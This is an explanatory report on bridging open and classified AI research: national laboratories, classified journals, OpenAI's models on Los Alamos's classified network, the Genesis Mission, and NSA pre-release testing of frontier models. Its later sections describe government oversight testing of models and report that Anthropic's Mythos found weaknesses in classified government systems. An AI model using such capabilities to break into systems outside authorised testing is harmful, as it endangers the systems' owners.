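| Waiting for software approval | Largely yes, as the ChatGPT delay suggests |
| Copying code onto an isolated network | No |
| Secure rooms and need-to-know rules | No |
| Contract disputes, such as the one with Anthropic | Yes |
| Pay far below what companies offer | Yes |

Pay may be the largest cost that would remain. Ordinary federal salaries are far below what the best AI researchers earn in industry. Under the January memo, the Pentagon is to use its special powers to offer higher pay, but competing with shares in OpenAI or Anthropic would take a great deal of money.

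Some of the burden of secrecy also comes from managing it badly. In October the Pentagon started a pilot programme that uses AI to handle classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). According to the memo behind it, outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying information cause "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission. Better procedures could reduce the paperwork without revealing any secrets.

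A private lab under government security rules would need clearances, an isolated network and secure rooms, but it could still set its own salaries and buy chips without a federal contract. A state programme has the same security rules plus government limits on pay and purchasing. Complaints about slow government AI are therefore a poor guide to how much security rules would slow a private lab, especially when they come from people using unclassified systems.

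## Can national laboratories, research centers and model testing connect the open and secret sides?

Some institutions do open and secret research under the same management, which avoids some of these problems. A new researcher there who faces a 243-day wait for a clearance can work on unclassified projects in the meantime. LASG, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, quotes Debra Rosenthal's 1990 account of the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories in *Working with Secrets*, a page of book extracts. According to Rosenthal, staff there started work before they had clearances, which they usually got within six months of joining.

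### Who runs the laboratories and centers

The US has several dozen federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), each run by a university, nonprofit or company under a long-term agreement. The center gets unusually close access to government plans and companies' confidential data, and in return it can't compete with ordinary companies for contracts. Its staff work for the organization that runs it, so the civil service pay scale doesn't apply to them.

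Sixteen of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). They own machines that few universities could afford, such as large particle accelerators, and let outside researchers use them. Outsiders had to push for this access. In 1963, the physicist Leon Lederman accused Brookhaven, a laboratory on Long Island, of favoring researchers from its own region, according to *The National Labs* (Hoddeson, 2004), a review of Peter Westwick's history of the laboratories.

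A university-affiliated research center is a similar body that belongs to a university and maintains expertise the Pentagon expects to need for a long time. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University is the best known. These centers are freer than FFRDCs to compete for other work.

The five FFRDCs below all work on both sides.

| Center | Who runs it, and for whom | Examples of open work | Examples of secret work |
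|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Triad National Security, for the Department of Energy | Materials, disease, power grids | Nuclear weapons |
| Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security, for the Department of Energy | Climate, laser fusion | Nuclear weapons |
| Lincoln Laboratory | MIT, for the Pentagon | Air traffic control, public test data | Radar, missile defense |
| Software Engineering Institute | Carnegie Mellon University, for the Pentagon | Public warnings about software flaws | Security of military systems |
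| Institute for Defense Analyses | An independent nonprofit, for the Pentagon and the NSA | Mathematics, science policy | Codebreaking, weapons analysis |

National laboratories and research centers keep classified and unclassified work physically apart. MIT does its classified research at Lincoln Laboratory, in a different town from its main campus. Livermore uses the El Capitan supercomputer for classified work and Tuolumne, a smaller computer of the same design, for unclassified work. A researcher can fix a program's bugs on Tuolumne, with advice from anyone in the world, and then move it to El Capitan once, which is much quicker than importing every correction.

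Many of the staff both hold clearances and publish, which partly solves the problem of having nothing to offer in exchange for information. A cleared researcher who also has an open project can describe it at a conference, ask for help with it, and use the answers in secret work. Such researchers are good candidates for the gatekeepers that Quist could not find in classified fields. But anyone who knows a secret result has to be careful about publishing anything close to it, so the exchange is hardest on the topics where it would help most.

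Academics also do classified work for short periods. JASON, a group of professors originally managed by the Institute for Defense Analyses, has spent part of each summer since 1960 working on technical problems for the government, many of them classified.

### What gets out

Before staff can publish a paper, a reviewer has to check it for classified information. At Los Alamos, documents that pass, including press releases, get a number beginning with LA-UR, for "unlimited release". Review delays publication, which matters more in fast-moving fields. At its fastest, the NanoGPT speedrun had a new record every six days on average, so a three-week review would have left a contestant about three records behind.

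Secret work can produce general methods that can be published safely without revealing their original purpose. In the 1960s Leonard Baum and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, in a center that worked for the NSA, studied how to infer a hidden sequence from an observed one. They published the mathematics from 1966 onwards. In the 1970s researchers at Carnegie Mellon and IBM used it in speech recognition to infer words from sounds, and it remained a standard method for decades.

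A better way to train a language model is also a general method, so a laboratory could publish it without revealing any secret data. But a rival could use it too, which would give a government that wants to stay ahead in AI a reason to keep it secret. The NSA had less reason to withhold Baum's theorems in 1966, when hardly anyone had a use for them.

Publishing also brings in criticism. In 1998 and 1999 Lincoln Laboratory released data for testing software that detects computer break-ins. Real traffic from an Air Force base was too sensitive, so the laboratory's engineers simulated traffic instead. John McHugh of the Software Engineering Institute published a long critique of the tests in 2000. Three years later, Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan, researchers in Florida, found that a routine number attached to each packet of data took certain values only during attacks. A program could therefore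 score well by checking that number, without learning anything about break-ins. Machine learning depends heavily on test data, and a flaw like this could go unnoticed for years in a classified test that few people see.

### Journals and reviews behind the wall

Scientists doing classified research have built their own versions of journals and conferences. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes a "classified community" that grew up in the national laboratories during the Cold War, with secret conferences, secret publications and committees whose members overlapped. Westwick thinks the scientists accepted secrecy for practical and patriotic reasons.

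The Pentagon's *Journal of Defense Research* began in 1969, and a Department of Defense memo describes its articles as refereed, meaning that other experts checked them before publication. In 1985 a Defense Science Board task force called it "mission essential" and the only classified journal of its type, according to the Federation of American Scientists. American intelligence agencies started another classified journal in 2013, the *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering (JSCoRE)*. According to an official NITRD notice, researchers doing secret cybersecurity work had previously had no well-known, secure place to publish good work.

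These journals help spread results between agencies, but outsiders learn little from them. When the NSA released the contents pages of the cybersecurity journal's first three volumes, it blacked out many titles. One of those titles had already appeared in a public report by Congress's auditors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity*.

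*An academic approach* (Spivey, 2026) gives a rare count of how much classified research is also published openly. It describes two collections of papers from *Weapons Review Letters*, a classified journal at Los Alamos, one on the Manhattan Project and one on early fusion research. Open journals published 23 of the 46 papers in the first collection and 14 of the 35 in the second. That is less than half of the work, although it was mostly about physics from the 1940s and 1950s. Bomb designs stay dangerous for much longer than AI training methods stay useful, so a secret AI programme could probably release a larger share of its old papers, which few people would need by then.

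Laboratories also bring in outside reviewers. One agenda from Los Alamos National Laboratory lists a review of its weapons science under Roy Schwitters, a University of Texas physicist who also led JASON. His two roles are an example of Westwick's overlapping committees. A reviewer who knows several secret programmes can spot a problem that one of them has already solved, but the programmes then depend on the opinions of the same few people.

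Another substitute is a second laboratory. Los Alamos and Livermore both design nuclear weapons and check each other's work, and Los Alamos physicists found the misleading mirrors in Livermore's X-ray laser tests. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) found that peer review between the weapons laboratories was healthy but design competition had weakened. The United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 and built no new designs since. An AI programme could set up two competing teams more cheaply, because each could train small models every day. But it would have to divide its best people between them.

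Some scientists in the classified community thought its substitutes for outside contact were poor. A young Los Alamos weapons designer told Rosenthal that his group had "no jury", so people could do very bad technical work without anyone knowing. He thought his colleagues mistook the physics of 1955 for current physics. Others said that academics refused to send them drafts of papers. These complaints date from the 1980s and come from a book about the oddities of weapons work, so we can't tell from them how common the problem was or whether it persists. But after about 40 years, the classified community evidently still had not replaced outside contact for everyone.

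### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a new supercomputer. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that Microsoft would help and the model would be o1 or another from the same series. The Albuquerque Journal reported that up to 15,000 scientists from several laboratories would have access.

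According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Venado spent its first year on open science, including materials research with a German center. The laboratory then moved the whole machine to a classified network, as it had always planned. By August 28, 2025, Venado was running OpenAI's o3 for researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Their topics included how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats.

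Getting from the agreement to a working model took roughly seven months, about as long as ChatGPT later took to reach the Pentagon's unclassified service. But OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April, so the laboratory's version was at most four and a half months old. Because the agreement covered a series of models instead of one version, the laboratory didn't have to start with o1, which was already out of date. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the August announcement, so Los Alamos was again slightly behind.

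The secret side received a finished model from the open side. At 40 percent of top speed, Venado's 2,560 Nvidia chips would need about three years to perform the 10²⁶ operations of a large training run.

In a fact sheet, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) proposes to go further and build frontier-class models using its experimental data, including data from weapons tests. No company has data like these, and nobody has been able to add to the American nuclear test results since 1992. The laboratory says the work depends on sustained investment, so it is an ambition rather than a current project. The laboratory could get much of the benefit sooner by training an existing open model on the same data.

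### The Genesis Mission

The largest government effort to connect the laboratories with AI companies is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a shared platform that will link supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and datasets.

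Genesis supported 297 projects in its first year. In October it awarded $159 million to 12 of the larger ones, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One team will simulate a fusion reactor, another will map RNA structures, and a third will design microchips that survive in space. Universities, companies and open laboratories lead most of the 12 projects.

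Companies and other outside groups can join a consortium, which the department set up in February. It had about 40 members in July and about 70 by November. The money comes from several places:

- About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.
- Companies have committed about $2.5 billion, mostly as computing time and access to models. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI.
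- Congress had not passed a 2027 budget for Genesis by late November. Both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft allowed about $468 million for Genesis work.

The company figures are probably too high, since a firm can value its own donated product at full price. Even the Senate's $468 million is less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

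Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, told Wilkinson after one year that it was making good progress but that a lack of money limited its impact. He called it a decade-long effort that could not succeed at the intended scale without Congress. Gil also said that getting existing datasets ready for AI would take a huge amount of work. This weakens one of the laboratories' main attractions for AI companies, because decades of unique measurements are of little use for training until somebody has cleaned and labeled them.

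National security is one of Genesis's three stated aims, but the announced projects are almost all open science. Even the 13 that Los Alamos and Sandia lead cover subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). The department would not list classified projects in a press release, so the announcements don't show how many there are. Most of the announced projects also use AI to study other subjects, whereas a secret AI programme would need better ways to build AI. Such a programme might benefit most directly from any open models Genesis produces, which it could copy onto an isolated network as it could any other open model.

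### Testing models before release

The newest connection is government testing of companies' unreleased models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does some of this testing. In August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

The NSA became more visibly involved in model testing this year. The June order on AI and security created a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. In August, a White House official described tests of whether a model can find software flaws or break into outside networks, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT*. The same month, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to all the models. Bennet (2026) notes in *Tim Kosiba*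 that Kosiba did not name any companies or confirm that one had given the NSA an unreleased model.

Reporting has revealed much more. In June an unnamed official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos had found weaknesses in classified government systems. Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's director, had said at a hearing that it broke into almost all of them within hours. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). In December VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He also reported the request that companies pause work on encryption.

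| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Companies can volunteer a model for testing up to a month before release | The presidential order |
| The NSA is talking to companies and wants access to all models | Its deputy director, in public |
| Mythos found weaknesses in classified systems | An unnamed official, and a senator citing the NSA's director |
| The NSA sometimes slows unreleased models | VandeHei, who names no sources |
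| The administration has rejected or pulled back several models | VandeHei, who names no sources |

In at least one publicly known case, the administration ordered Anthropic in June to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for all its customers. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives objected that Mythos was good at finding flaws, but not uniquely so, and that the order took a useful tool away from defenders. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Closer ties with the government can therefore bring citizenship rules and restricted access to open research, where they would slow researchers who aren't involved in secret work.

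Early testing is useful to a secret programme, but limited. If a company uses a model internally for four months and gives it to the NSA for the last month, the agency still sees it three months after the company's engineers do. Like readers of a system card, testers also learn what a model can do but not how the company trained it.

The companies may learn less in return. If Mythos did find holes in classified systems, the details are presumably classified too, so most of Anthropic's engineers could not study them. A government can sometimes get around this by sharing something derived from its secrets. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, announced a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones. The government's experts gave the company a list of warning signs but kept the underlying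 weapons knowledge secret. In early tests the filter was correct about 96 percent of the time.

### Does any of this make secret research faster?

More passes from the open side to the secret side than the other way. In 2025 a supercomputer and a frontier model were moved onto Los Alamos's classified network, but researchers there can send out only what a reviewer approves.

The time this saves is harder to estimate. Los Alamos got o3 within four and a half months of its release, which seems quick for a classified system, but there is no similar agency without an open side to compare it with. The laboratory also had an eager supplier and good engineers, which may explain the speed.

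Sandia National Laboratories provides a clearer example of saved time. It reports that one of its teams replaced an old research network and got approval to operate the new one in seven months, a process that typically takes 18 to 24. But the new network is unclassified, and the team attributes the speed to gathering requirements while it was already building. Any agency could copy this good management practice without having an open side.

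A better test would record when each commercial model became public, when it reached each classified network, and when researchers there first got a useful result from it. The test could then compare agencies that have large open programmes with agencies that have none. It would take fairly little work, because the agencies must already know most of these dates. It would only measure how fast models arrive, so a programme that invents its own methods would need a separate comparison.

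Any benefit also depends on keeping the people who work on both sides. A national laboratory can pay more than the civil service, but it can't match what frontier AI companies offer. Letting staff publish makes it easier to recruit them, but companies can also use their papers to find people to hire. Weapons scientists in the 1980s, by contrast, had trouble leaving because they could not list classified projects on a public résumé. One told Rosenthal that leaving got harder the longer you stayed.
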